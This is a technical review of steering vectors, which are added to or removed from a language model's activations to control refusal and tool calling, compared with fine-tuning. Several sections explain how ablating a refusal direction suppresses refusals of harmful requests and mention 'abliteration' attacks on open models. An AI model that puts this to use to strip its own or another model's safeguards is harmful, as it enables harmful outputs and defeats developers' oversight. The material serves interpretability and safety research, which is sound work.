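# Steering vectors as a substitute for fine-tuning in controlling when a model acts or abstains

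## How a steering vector is found, applied and tested

A steering vector is a list of numbers that a developer adds to a language model's internal state while the model runs, to change how it behaves. Adding one such vector can make a chat model refuse a request it would otherwise grant, and removing the same vector from the internal state can make the model grant a request it would otherwise refuse. Neither operation changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training.

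Developers want to control when a model acts and when it abstains, which means withholding an answer or action because a request is dangerous or ambiguous, or because the model lacks the answer. For example, a medical chatbot should not give a dose when it has no reliable figure, and a coding agent should run a program when the task needs it and otherwise just reply. Developers usually get such behaviour by fine-tuning, which changes a model's weights through further training on examples or rewards. Writing the rule into the prompt takes less work. Steering is another option, but it is not yet clear whether it could replace fine-tuning for this purpose.

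There is some reason to expect steering to work better for controlling when a model acts or abstains than for other uses. A chat model can already answer and refuse, so the developer only needs a way to switch between the two, and that switch might be simple enough to lie along one direction in the model's internal state. A direction that mediates a yes-or-no decision in this way is a behavioural gate. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) doubted that steering could teach a model a new skill, and they called fine-tuning the more flexible tool.

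### What the vector acts on

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes that list through a stack of layers. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) studies Llama 2 7B Chat, which has 32 layers and uses 4,096 numbers per token. Each layer computes an update from the token's current list and the lists for earlier tokens, then adds it to the current list. The running total is called the residual stream, and its value at one layer for one token is called an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the final activation into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. It uses these scores to pick the next token, adds that token to the end of the text, and repeats the process.

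Every layer adds to the stream, so a developer can add to it too. For this to have a sensible effect, the target behaviour must correspond roughly to a direction in activation space. Braun distinguishes a weak form of this idea, that some features are approximately directions, from a strong form, that nearly all are, and judges the strong form almost certainly false for today's architecture. Steering only requires the target behaviour to be one of the features that are approximately directions.

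### The three formulas

To find a vector, a developer collects one set of prompts on which the model shows the behaviour and a contrasting set on which it does not. The developer records the activation at a chosen layer for each prompt and takes the difference of means:

v = (average activation on the first set) − (average activation on the second set)

Suppose an activation had two numbers instead of thousands. On two prompts that the model refuses, the activations are (3, 5) and (5, 5), which average to (4, 5). On two prompts that it answers, they are (0, 1) and (2, 1), which average to (1, 1). The steering vector is then v = (4, 5) − (1, 1) = (3, 4).

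The developer can now add this vector to any activation h:

h′ = h + αv

The number α is the steering strength. A value of 1 adds the whole vector, 0.5 adds half of it, and a negative value moves the activation in the opposite direction. With α = 1, the answered prompt at (2, 1) moves to (5, 5), the same point as one of the refused prompts. If the direction controls the decision, the model should now refuse.

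Directional ablation takes something away instead. The length of v is √(3² + 4²) = 5, so dividing by 5 gives the unit vector v̂ = (0.6, 0.8). The dot product h · v̂ measures how far h extends along that direction, and ablation subtracts precisely that much:

h′ = h − (h · v̂)v̂

For the refused prompt at (5, 5), the dot product is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7, and h′ = (5, 5) − 7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6). This removes the activation's component along v and leaves its component perpendicular to v unchanged.

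| Intervention | Answered prompt, at (2, 1) | Its component along v | Refused prompt, at (5, 5) | Its component along v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1) | 2 | (5, 5) | 7 |
| Add v | (5, 5) | 7 | (8, 9) | 12 |
| Subtract v | (−1, −3) | −3 | (2, 1) | 2 |
| Ablate v | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 |

Addition shifts every activation by the same amount. The refused prompt, which needed no push, ends up at 12, far beyond anything in the original data. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) criticises plain addition for ignoring how much of the behaviour is already present, which means that the strength setting alone does not determine the outcome. Ablation does bring every activation to the same value along v, but that value is zero, which may not be typical. In the example, the prompts that the model answers average 1.4.

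### Origins

Subramani (2026), in *Harnessing the Latent Space*, traces the method to 2019 experiments on an older kind of network and to a 2022 paper that coined the term "steering vector". The term then meant only a vector, found by optimisation, that made a frozen model reproduce one exact sentence. The 2022 paper also averaged such vectors over positive and over negative reviews and used the difference to flip the sentiment of a sentence. Four papers in 2023 gave the technique roughly its present form. In June, *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) pushed the outputs of selected attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information between tokens, towards truthful answers. In August, Turner and colleagues introduced activation addition, which needs only one pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". In October, *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and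 colleagues, 2023) set out a wider programme that covered both reading concepts from activations and controlling them. In December, *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023, often cited under the name Rimsky) introduced contrastive activation addition, which averaged over hundreds of pairs to reduce the noise in the vector.

### Choices that the formulas leave open

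The formulas leave researchers to choose which prompts to contrast, which layer and tokens to steer, and how strongly to steer them. Panickssery and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, each in two copies that differed only in the final answer letter, so that everything else about the question cancelled out in the subtraction. They tried every layer of Llama 2 7B Chat, found the largest effects around layer 13, and added the vector at every position after the user's prompt. They chose the layer and measured the effect on the same 50 questions, which probably inflates the result a little. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) describes a stricter procedure, in which the researchers chose their layers on 128 separate questions before using the 512 test questions.

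Panickssery and colleagues measured the probability that Llama 2 13B Chat gave to the refusing answer. It was 0.78 without steering, 0.86 after they added the refusal vector and 0.56 after they subtracted it. When a system prompt already told the model to refuse, the probability was 0.95, and adding the vector lowered it to 0.92. With only 50 questions, a drop of 0.03 is weak evidence of a real decrease, but adding a vector at a fixed strength is evidently of little use when the probability of the behaviour is already close to 1.

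### Two tests and two controls

A difference of means captures everything that separates the two sets of prompts. If the refused prompts also happened to be longer or ruder, v will partly encode length or rudeness. Researchers therefore test the direction by intervening on the model. In a sufficiency test, they add the direction where the behaviour is absent and check whether the behaviour appears. In a necessity test, they remove the direction where the behaviour is present and check whether it disappears. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, require both before they count a behaviour as controllable, because passing the first test does not imply passing the second.

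Either test can yield a plain count of changed decisions. Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, also turned both into scores. They looked at the logit of the special token with which a model begins a tool call, meaning a request to run some outside program:

sufficiency = (logit after adding v − logit on no-call prompts) ÷ gap

necessity = (logit on call prompts − logit after removing v) ÷ gap

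The gap is the average logit on prompts that lead to a call minus the average on prompts that do not. In Qwen3-8B those averages were 32.28 and 25.11, a gap of 7.17. Adding the vector raised the lower average by 7.39 to 32.50, for a sufficiency score of 7.39 ÷ 7.17, or about 1.03. Removing the vector lowered the higher average to 24.80, for a necessity score of 1.04. A score of 1 means the average shifted by exactly the gap, so both shifts were slightly larger than the gap.

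Gong and colleagues subtracted the vector rather than ablating it. Subtraction shows that a push in the opposite direction stops the behaviour. A hard enough push might do that even if the model did not normally rely on the vector's direction, so subtraction is weaker evidence than ablation that the direction is necessary.

Any large disturbance will change some outputs, so researchers repeat the intervention with a random vector of equal length to measure how many. On requests that contained no explicit command, Gong and colleagues' vector at one and a half times its normal strength stopped every tool call, but a random vector of the same length stopped 16.2 per cent of them. Li and colleagues ran a similar comparison on LLaMA-7B, tuning the strength separately for each direction. The share of answers that were both truthful and informative was 30.5 per cent without steering, 31.2 per cent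 with a random direction and 42.3 per cent with a difference-of-means direction.

The control has to compare the behaviour itself, because the overall amount of change can be misleading. Turner and colleagues found that a random vector changed the next-token probabilities of the small model GPT-2-XL more than an "anger" vector of the same length did, but left the character of the text much as it was. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* uses activation patching, which swaps in an activation from another run. Its controls include random perturbations of equal length and replacing an activation with itself. The second control should change nothing, so any effect points to a fault in the set-up.

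The other control is to check that the text still makes sense, because steering too strongly makes it incoherent. In one of Subramani's examples, steering towards negative sentiment turned "the taste is excellent!" into "the taste is bitter and bitter" and, at a higher strength, into a loop of the same few words. This check matters more when the behaviour is abstention, because gibberish contains no tool call and so can look like abstention. Gibberish also contains no refusal, so a researcher who ablates a refusal direction and only counts refusals would score an incoherent model as a success.

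Wang and colleagues count a response only if it is coherent and shows the behaviour after addition, or is coherent and no longer shows it after ablation. Their score is the share of responses that count. A second language model judges the responses and rejects one if, for instance, the same phrase recurs four or more times. When Wang and colleagues ablated three or five directions at once in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the responses began to lose coherence and the score fell.

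A steered model can write coherent text that is still useless. Li and colleagues found that steering LLaMA-7B more strongly towards truth made it reply "I have no comment" more often, and they remark that a model could be perfectly truthful by always giving that reply. Any test of a vector for abstaining therefore has to include requests that deserve an answer and penalise over-refusal, where the model declines those requests.

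### What a pass does not prove

More than one vector may pass the same sufficiency test. Suppose that in the two-number example the later layers use only the second number. Then adding (3, 4), (0, 4) or (−7, 4) has the same effect on the output, although the three vectors point in different directions. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) state the general case in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*. For small pushes, a matrix J describes how a change in the activation alters the logits. If a nonzero vector v₀ satisfies Jv₀ = 0, then J(v + v₀) = Jv, so adding v + v₀ has the same effect as adding v. Scaling v₀ gives infinitely many such equivalent vectors.

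In the necessity test, ablating (3, 4) from the refused prompt at (5, 5) lowers the second number from 5 to −0.6. Ablating (−7, 4) from the same prompt raises it to about 5.9, so the model would still refuse. Two vectors that have the same effect when added can therefore have different effects when removed, which is a good reason to run both tests.

It is less certain how closely real models follow the algebra. Venkatesh and Kurapath added random perpendicular vectors to steering vectors for traits such as politeness and found negligible differences in the output of two models. However, they gave the random vectors a length of one without scaling the steering vectors to match, so the random vectors may have been tiny by comparison. They also found that some pairs of vectors from two extraction methods gave similar scores despite pointing in nearly unrelated or even partly opposite directions,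 but this would also happen if neither vector had much effect on the model. Wang and colleagues provide firmer evidence because they measured whether each direction produced and suppressed the behaviour. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, averaging and two standard methods of finding the main axis of a set of activations each gave a direction that controlled the refusal of harmful requests. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, two of the three methods did.

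Having many vectors that work is harmless, even convenient, for a developer who only wants the behaviour. It matters to anyone who wants to treat a vector as an explanation of how the model decides. It also matters for side effects, because the matrix J changes from prompt to prompt, so vectors that have the same effect on the test prompts may have different effects on others.

A finding that a direction is necessary applies only to the layers, token positions and prompts that the researcher tried. Wang and colleagues could suppress refusals of harmful requests by ablating a single direction. The same ablation did little when the model had been instructed to refuse everything, so the model evidently had another way to refuse. Gong and colleagues stopped every tool call on their short matched prompts, but only 36.7 per cent in long agent sessions with thousands of tokens of earlier context.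 A failure to find an effect can also be specific to the layers and positions tested. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* reports that in Gemma-4-E4B-it, later computation never uses the activations from layer 23 onward at any position except the last. Intervening on those activations at earlier positions could not change the answer, whatever the direction represented.

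### Fine-tuning and its practical terms

Fine-tuning produces the same behaviours by changing the model's weights. In supervised fine-tuning, developers give the model prompts with the answers they want, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make those answers more probable. To teach abstention, they include prompts for which the right answer is a refusal or "I don't know". Preference training uses comparisons between a better and a worse answer. Developers may train a separate model to predict which answers people prefer and use its predictions as a reward, or train on the comparisons directly.

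LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, reduces how many numbers fine-tuning has to train. It freezes a weight matrix W, trains two thin matrices, B and A, and adds their product to W, giving W′ = W + BA. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, that means training 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million.

Steering can work with very little data. Turner and colleagues used a single pair of prompts, and Li and colleagues report that as few as 40 samples were enough to locate useful directions. Most later work uses a few hundred, which is also enough for a small fine-tuning run. Panickssery and colleagues used the same questions for both methods. Fine-tuning Llama 2 7B Chat on 1,000 examples took ten minutes on two graphics processors, and making a steering vector took under five minutes on one. Steering therefore saved at least three quarters of the processor time, though fine-tuning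 took little time to begin with. Neither time includes searching for a good layer and strength or testing the result. The memory saving may matter more for large models, because finding a difference of means only requires running the model, while training also requires computing how each weight should change.

Steering is easier to undo and adjust than fine-tuning. A developer can turn the vector off between one request and the next, or raise α slightly for a cautious customer. Ordinary fine-tuning produces a single altered model, and undoing the change means reloading the old weights. LoRA falls in between, since a developer can keep BA as a separate file and detach it. However, Li and colleagues found no theoretical rule for choosing the best α and recommend trial and error.

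Steering requires reading and changing a model's activations. Turner and colleagues noted that, as of 2024, commercial interfaces generally did not allow this. A company can steer its own model, and anyone can steer a model whose weights are public. Customers of a closed model mostly cannot steer it, though some companies have sold fine-tuning of closed models as a service.

Steering takes almost no extra computation at run time, because it adds one fixed vector per steered layer. Li and colleagues wrote their vectors permanently into the model's bias terms, which are constants that a layer adds anyway. This removes the extra step and turns steering into a small edit of the weights, but the vector can no longer be switched off. A vector on its own also affects every input alike. A developer who wants refusals only on some subjects needs a steering condition, a rule that decides for each input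 or token whether and how strongly to steer, and that rule adds some computation.

Steering and fine-tuning can be combined, but their effects do not always add up. When Panickssery and colleagues steered models they had already fine-tuned for the same behaviour, steering pushed the behaviour further in both directions for three of seven behaviours. But adding the refusal vector to the model fine-tuned to refuse made it refuse less.

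## Refusing harmful requests

During fine-tuning, chat models learn to refuse harmful requests. If the decision to refuse depends on a single direction in the model's activations, a developer could make the model more or less cautious by adding a vector, with no further training. The safeguard would also be fragile, because anyone who can run the model on their own hardware could interfere with that direction.

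### The 2024 experiments

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for such a direction in 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma and Llama families, ranging from 1.8 billion to 72 billion weights. For each model, they recorded activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions.

A chat template adds a few fixed tokens after each request to mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the model's. At those tokens the model has processed the whole request but has not started its answer, so a decision to refuse may already be visible there. Arditi and colleagues computed a difference of means at each of these tokens in each layer, which would yield 160 candidate vectors for a model with 32 layers and five such tokens. They compared the candidates on a separate set of prompts and kept the one that controlled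 refusal best while changing little else about the model's answers to harmless requests.

The chosen vectors passed both the sufficiency test and the necessity test. Adding them made the models refuse harmless requests, and ablating them greatly reduced refusals of harmful ones. Ablation barely changed most scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, but it lowered scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. Some TruthfulQA questions concern conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which are close to the subjects a cautious model declines to discuss.

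Arditi and colleagues called their result an existence proof that these models contain a suitable direction. They did not claim to have found the best way to extract it or to know what it represents. Because the vector comes from a contrast between harmful and harmless requests, it could represent either the harm in the request or the decision to refuse. Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, cite later work by Zhao and colleagues, who separated the two and found harmfulness mainly at the last token of the request and refusal at the template tokens that follow.

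Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, write that the finding soon led to attacks known as "abliteration", which remove refusal from open models.

In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) repeated the sufficiency test on three newer models. They made difference-of-means vectors in the same way and added them while the models responded to 100 harmless requests. Gemma 2 2B refused all of them, Qwen 3 8B refused 98 per cent and Llama 3.2 3B refused 97 per cent.

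Steering also has a larger effect when it is stronger. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) steered eight models along their own refusal directions, at only two token positions and only while the model was reading the prompt. Adding the direction to unaltered texts raised refusal by 0.04 to 0.39, on a scale where 1 means refusing every time. When extra words at the end of a text had made refusal more likely, subtracting the direction cancelled 41 to 92 per cent of the increase. At half the strength, steering had a smaller effect in the same direction.

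Random directions of equal length changed refusal by at most 0.02. The refusal direction might have had a larger effect only because it disturbs the model more, so the experiments also used random vectors scaled up by a factor of 1.7 to 4.7, until they changed the model's harmless output as much as the refusal direction did. These vectors still affected refusal less than the refusal direction in every model. This is good evidence that the direction itself matters, but the effects varied widely, so a developer would have to calibrate the strength for each model.

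### How many directions a refusal needs

Wang and colleagues turned the phrase "a single direction" into something measurable. They define the steering dimensionality of a behaviour as the smallest number of directions that a developer must use together to control it reliably. With k directions, adding means adding a weighted sum of all k vectors, and ablation means removing everything in the activation that lies along any combination of them. Let S(k) be the share of responses that stay coherent and change as intended. A behaviour has dimensionality t when:

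S(k + 1) ≥ S(k) for every k below t

S(k) ≈ S(t) for every k from t upwards

Each extra direction up to t improves control or at least doesn't reduce it, and directions beyond t make little difference. Both conditions must hold for adding and for ablating. The score must also level off at a high value, because the score of a method that never works levels off too.

A dimensionality of one means that one direction is enough, not that it is the only one that works.

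Wang and colleagues tested one, two, three and five directions in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For harmful requests, one direction worked nearly as well as five. Adding it produced refusals, and ablating it suppressed them even when the prompt reminded the model to decline anything harmful. This agrees with what Arditi and colleagues found in 2024.

Refusal was much harder to control when the prompt instructed it. In these tests, the prompt told the model to decline everything, and the requests were harmless, such as a question about the difference between nuclear fission and fusion. The replies read much like safety refusals. Wang and colleagues built new vectors for this case from 200 pairs of refusing and helpful replies, but even five directions together did not control it reliably. In Llama, adding more than about three directions brought no further improvement, and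 ablation failed in every setting they tried. In Qwen, ablation changed the refusals but also made the text less coherent.

The comparison has a weakness, because the two sets of vectors came from different kinds of contrast. For safety refusals, Wang and colleagues compared harmful with harmless requests before the model had replied. For refusal on instruction, they compared activations at the end of finished replies, after the model had already decided whether to refuse, so those vectors may partly encode what a refusal looks like as text. Comparing the same harmless request with and without the instruction to refuse would have been a closer match, and a single direction from that contrast might have worked.

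This weakness does not affect Wang and colleagues' other result, that ablating the safety direction did little to stop refusals that the model was instructed to make. A developer therefore cannot assume that a vector for safety refusals also controls refusals specified in a system prompt. However, two small models and 50 prompts per setting are too few to determine how many dimensions refusal has in general.

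### Several directions with nearly the same effect

Joad and colleagues looked at a wider range of refusals. They sorted prompts into 11 categories, including hate speech, help with crimes, requests for professional advice, tasks beyond the model's abilities, questions with missing information and questions that treat the model as a person. For each category they computed a refusal direction in Gemma-2-9B-it, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen-7B-Chat.

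The directions clearly differed. For most pairs in Gemma, the cosine of the angle between them was between 0.4 and 0.6, where 1 means they point the same way and 0 means they are perpendicular. Joad and colleagues used only 32 prompts on each side of the contrast, so sampling noise probably accounts for some of the difference. But noise would not explain why the safety categories resembled one another more than they resembled categories such as missing information.

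Despite these differences, the vectors had much the same effect when added. Joad and colleagues tested them on 200 prompts, selected so that each unsteered model refused 50 of the 100 harmful prompts and 50 of the 100 harmless ones, and was therefore correct on half. In Gemma, all 11 directions raised refusals to at least 92 per cent of the harmful prompts and 93 per cent of the harmless ones. Across all three models, the share of correct decisions stayed between 47.5 and 53.5 per cent, because steering added about as many refusals of harmless prompts as it prevented answers to harmful ones.

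The vectors' effects may look more alike than they are, because differences between them can't show when a model refuses almost everything. Joad and colleagues also tried weaker strengths, and refusals of harmful and harmless prompts still rose together, though a little more slowly for the categories unrelated to safety. One vector, for incomplete requests in Qwen, barely changed the refusal rates, which ended at 50 per cent for harmful prompts and 47 per cent for harmless ones.

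The categories differed more in how the steered model worded its refusals. Directions from incomplete requests made it express confusion briefly, while directions from questions that treat the model as a person made it stress that it was not human. Directions from safety prompts made it mention harm and illegality.

Removing a direction also showed differences that had not appeared when it was added. Ablating a safety direction suppressed safety refusals, but the models still refused roughly 30 to 50 per cent of the prompts in the four categories about missing information, missing abilities and treating the model as a person. Ablating a direction computed from all 11 categories suppressed refusals much more widely.

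Joad and colleagues tried to explain this pattern using sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few active features, each with its own direction. Some refusal features were active across all the categories, but many others were specific to one or two and matched a particular style or subject. Averaging the directions of ten refusal features from a single category gave a vector that again raised refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts. Random sets of ten features had much weaker effects.

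Refusal directions can differ and still each be enough to make a model refuse. Suppose an activation has three numbers. The first determines whether the model refuses, the second adds warnings about harm, and the third adds remarks about being a machine. Dangerous requests might give the refusal direction (1, 1, 0), and questions that treat the model as a person might give (1, 0, 1). The cosine between them is 0.5, in the middle of the range that Joad and colleagues measured. Adding either vector raises the first number by 1, so both cause a refusal, with different wording.

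At an activation of (1, 0, 1), the model is refusing because the user treated it as a person. Ablating (1, 1, 0) moves the activation to (0.5, −0.5, 1). This only halves the first number, which may not be enough to prevent the refusal. Ablating the shared part, (1, 0, 0), would bring that number to zero for both kinds of request. Real models have thousands of dimensions and may not divide up so neatly, but the example reproduces the main results, in which different directions have similar effects when added and incomplete effects when removed.

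Khindkar and Povarova tested the link between direction and wording more directly in Gemma-2-9B-it by comparing requests for harmful content with questions about the model's own instructions, such as "What is your system prompt?". The directions for the two kinds of request were about 75 degrees apart. When they added the harmful-content direction to the questions about instructions, the model still refused more than 80 per cent of the time, but its wording changed. Words and phrases typical of safety refusals rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens, against 1.13 to 2.16 with random vectors. The count included stock phrases such as "I cannot provide", so part of the increase is a shift towards more formulaic refusals.

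They also tested whether the features were necessary for refusal by switching off 250 sparse autoencoder features at a time. Switching off the features tied to harmful content cut refusals of harmful requests from 100 to 55 per cent and left refusals of questions about instructions at 100 per cent. Switching off the features tied to those questions cut their refusals from 100 to 35 per cent and left refusals of harmful requests at 95 per cent. However, many of the lost refusals became evasions, and the model rarely disclosed more than before.

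The sufficiency test gave weaker results. Khindkar and Povarova turned up each set of features while the model answered 50 ordinary questions, and the model refused 16 per cent of them with one set and 14 per cent with the other. Random features caused no refusals in 150 trials. In one refusal, the model described learning Spanish as "a complex and potentially dangerous endeavor". Most of these tests used only 10 to 20 prompts per category, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The results still support the view that a model's refusals have a part in common but are not identical.

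### What the vector does inside the model

Cheng and colleagues asked how adding a vector at one layer changes a whole reply. One likely route is through the attention heads in later layers. For each token, a head assigns weights, called attention scores, to that token and every earlier one, and these weights sum to 1. The head also computes a value from each token's activation and writes the weighted average of those values into the residual stream.

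Let aⱼ be the weight on token j, hⱼ its activation and W the matrix that turns activations into the head's output. If a developer adds αs to every activation, where s is the steering vector, the output becomes:

Σ aⱼ(hⱼ + αs)W = Σ aⱼhⱼW + αsW

The attention weights add up to 1, so they drop out of the last term. If we ignore the rescaling that models apply before each layer, the vector adds the same amount to the head's output regardless of which tokens the head attends to. The vector could also change the output indirectly by altering the attention weights.

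To measure this indirect effect, Cheng and colleagues ran each model without steering, stored its attention scores and made the steered model use them for every new token. Freezing the scores in this way reduced steering's effect by an average of 8.83 per cent across three models and both directions of steering, while freezing the values reduced it by 64 per cent. The difference was especially large in Llama 3.2 3B, where the steered model refused all but 3 per cent of harmless requests. It answered 14 per cent with frozen scores and 99 per cent with frozen values.

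Within attention, the vector thus works mainly by changing the information that heads pass on, and very little by changing which tokens they attend to. It also acts through the feed-forward block in each layer, which processes one token at a time. When Cheng and colleagues removed the vector from the input to these blocks, its effect fell by 45 per cent, almost as much as the 47 per cent drop from removing its direct contribution to the attention values. These percentages overlap, so they should not be added. Cheng and colleagues did not examine what the feed-forward blocks compute.

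Converting each attention head's term sW into scores for the words in the vocabulary shows which words the head makes more likely. One head in Gemma 2 2B favoured words such as "prohibition" and "forbidding", and another favoured "never". In some cases, converting the steering vector itself in the same way gave no meaningful words, even though the heads' terms gave recognisable words about refusal.

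Between 8 and 11 per cent of the connections between each model's components, counting from the steered layer onward, were enough to recover 85 per cent of the steering effect. In Gemma and Llama, Cheng and colleagues also trained vectors by two other methods. These pointed in quite different directions from the difference of means, with cosines between 0.10 and 0.42, but worked through largely the same connections, with overlaps of about 90 per cent or more. The connections found for one vector also carried most of the effect of another, while a random set twice as large carried less than 10 per cent. This fits Joad and colleagues' finding that different refusal directions have similar effects.

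Cheng and colleagues set most of the vector's entries to zero, keeping those with the largest estimated influence on refusal. The vector retained most of its effect after they dropped about 85 per cent of the entries in Gemma, 88 per cent in Qwen and 96 per cent in Llama. Dropping 40 per cent of the entries at random also did little damage, which suggests that the signal is spread redundantly over many entries rather than confined to a few.

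The results cover only refusal, in three fairly small models, with the vector added at one layer in each. They show that the refusal vector's direct contribution is about the same for every prompt, which helps explain why adding it makes models refuse harmless requests along with harmful ones.

### Models that reason before they answer

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps (a chain of thought) before answering. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) tested how this reasoning affects steering in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They used 100 harmful requests, all of which the model refused without steering. They then steered it away from refusal and varied what happened to the reasoning.

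| Reasoning before the answer | Steering | Refusals reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Original, from the unsteered run | Off | 0% |
| Original, from the unsteered run | On | 39% |
| Removed | On | 70% |
| Written again under steering | On | 94% |
| Taken from a steered run | Off | 48% |

When the model's original reasoning, which led towards a refusal, was left in place, steering reversed the refusal in only 39 per cent of cases. Computing the vector at the end of the reasoning, instead of at the end of the request, raised this only to 43 per cent. Steering was much more effective when the reasoning was removed, and more effective still when the model wrote new reasoning under steering. That new reasoning reversed 48 per cent of refusals even after Yang and colleagues had switched the vector off.

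In this model, the decision depends on the written reasoning as well as the activations when it answers. A vector applied only to the final answer has to counteract the effect of everything the model has already written. Steering from the start also changes the reasoning, which then supports the changed decision.

Measurement error is unlikely to explain differences this large. In a small check, searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry" recognised only 36 per cent of this model's refusals, but a safety classifier agreed with human labels on 86 per cent of 50 responses. The percentages appear to come from whichever layer worked best on the test prompts, which would make them somewhat optimistic. The 70 per cent figure is harder to interpret than the others because training did not prepare the model to have its reasoning removed.

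Yang and colleagues noticed that the original reasoning tended to mention ethical objections that the steered reasoning left out, but they did not test whether those objections caused the refusals. They studied only one model of modest size and tried only to reduce refusal, so their results don't show whether existing reasoning would counteract as strongly a vector that pushes towards refusal.

### Refusal after different kinds of fine-tuning

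Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, asked whether the way a model learns to refuse affects how well steering works later. They took versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B without chat training and fine-tuned each by three methods: plain supervised fine-tuning; reasoning-augmented fine-tuning, which added an explanation of why each request was safe or harmful; and ORPO, a form of preference training.

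The table gives two error rates for each model. The number before the slash is the percentage of 2,000 disguised harmful prompts that got past the model's refusals. The number after it is the percentage of 250 harmless but suspicious-sounding prompts that the model refused.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.5 / 6.0 | 59.1 / 0.4 | 51.2 / 17.2 |
| Supervised | 47.8 / 59.6 | 44.2 / 36.0 | 35.3 / 62.4 |
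| With reasoning | 45.3 / 42.8 | 38.6 / 0.8 | 36.6 / 24.0 |
| ORPO | 21.8 / 34.4 | 3.4 / 31.6 | 18.8 / 32.0 |

ORPO made the models safest against harmful prompts, but it also caused considerable over-refusal. Its advantage may come partly from its training data. The other two methods used 16,000 ordinary prompts and 4,000 safety prompts, whereas ORPO, which requires paired answers, used 11,179 prompts that seem to come only from the safety dataset.

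Fine-tuning can improve refusals in a way that adding a fixed steering vector cannot easily match. Gemma trained with reasoning let through about 20 percentage points fewer harmful prompts than the untrained version, while over-refusal rose by less than half a point. A model can be thought of as scoring each request and refusing those above a threshold. Adding the same vector to all activations raises all the scores by roughly the same amount, which has the same effect as lowering the threshold. Fine-tuning can also change the order of the scores by raising those of harmful requests and leaving those of harmless ones where they are. In Joad and colleagues' tests, steering moved the threshold but did not separate harmful from harmless requests any better.

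Moving the threshold is still useful when training has put it in the wrong place. Nguyen and colleagues steered the ORPO version of Gemma away from refusal, and over-refusal fell from 31.2 to 20.4 per cent while the share of harmful prompts that succeeded rose only slightly. A developer could use this method to correct an overcautious model with little compute.

Steering towards refusal gave mixed results, depending on the training method and the layer. Nguyen and colleagues found that steering worked better at the layers where the refusal direction was largest than at those where swapping activations had the greatest effect on refusal. In Gemma, it reduced the share of harmful prompts that succeeded by 18.8 percentage points after training with reasoning, but by only 8 points after plain supervised training. Switching from supervised training to ORPO reduced it by about 41 points. In the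 supervised version of Qwen, steering reduced the share by 28.2 points, compared with 16.5 points from switching to ORPO. However, steering at those layers also caused Qwen's score on a general knowledge test to collapse, so it was no real substitute for ORPO.

The side effects of steering differed just as much between model families. Gemma's knowledge scores stayed within a few points, while the supervised version of Llama fell from 35.5 per cent to 16.5 per cent at a steering strength of 5 and to zero at a strength of 10. Random guessing on this four-option test would score about 25 per cent, so the model had evidently stopped producing usable answers.

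Nguyen and colleagues attribute the collapse to an overlap between the parts of Llama that handle safety and those that store knowledge. Excessive steering strength is another possible cause. Joad and colleagues, who scaled all their directions to a length of one, used a strength of 100 in Gemma-2-9B-it but only 2.5 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The same strength can therefore have a mild effect in one model and an extreme effect in another. A fair comparison of side effects would first choose strengths that change refusal by the same amount.

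In all three model families, each training method also changed the refusal direction, and each produced a different one. Supervised training and ORPO produced directions closer to each other than to the one produced by training with reasoning. An old refusal vector may therefore no longer work after further fine-tuning, so developers should at least repeat the tests of strength, over-refusal and general ability before using it.

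## Calling a tool or answering directly

Tool calls are easier to count than refusals, which can take many forms and so have to be identified by a classifier or a second model. In models such as Qwen3, every tool call opens with the same special token, which marks what follows as a command for the surrounding software. If the model calls a tool straight away, its reply begins with that token, so a researcher can read the decision from that token's score without generating any text.

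This measure misses some calls, because a model sometimes writes a sentence or two before calling a tool, and reasoning models write out their reasoning first. It also counts calls that begin correctly but name a tool that doesn't exist.

### A vector from one changed verb

Gong and colleagues built their tool-call vector from pairs of coding requests that differed in one verb. They gave Qwen3-8B a tool for writing files. The model called the tool when a request began with a verb such as "save" or "write", and replied in text when the same request began with "explore" or "discuss". They kept only pairs that showed this contrast, using 300 to make the vector and 200 to test it.

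To find which activations determine whether the model calls a tool, the researchers copied activations from the "save" version of a prompt into the "explore" version, one layer and one token at a time. The swap had its effect at the verb in earlier layers and at the last token of the prompt in later layers, where the model predicts the start of its reply. At layer 24, swapping the activation at that last token made the model call a tool on every test prompt.

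The tool-call vector is the difference of means at that point. Adding it made the model call the tool on all the "explore" prompts, and subtracting it stopped every call on the "save" prompts. These results agree with the earlier normalised scores of 1.03 for sufficiency and 1.04 for necessity. Layer 24 was the earliest of the four layers tested at which both interventions worked completely. Two layers earlier, adding the vector produced calls on 82 per cent of prompts, and subtracting it left 45.7 per cent of calls in place.

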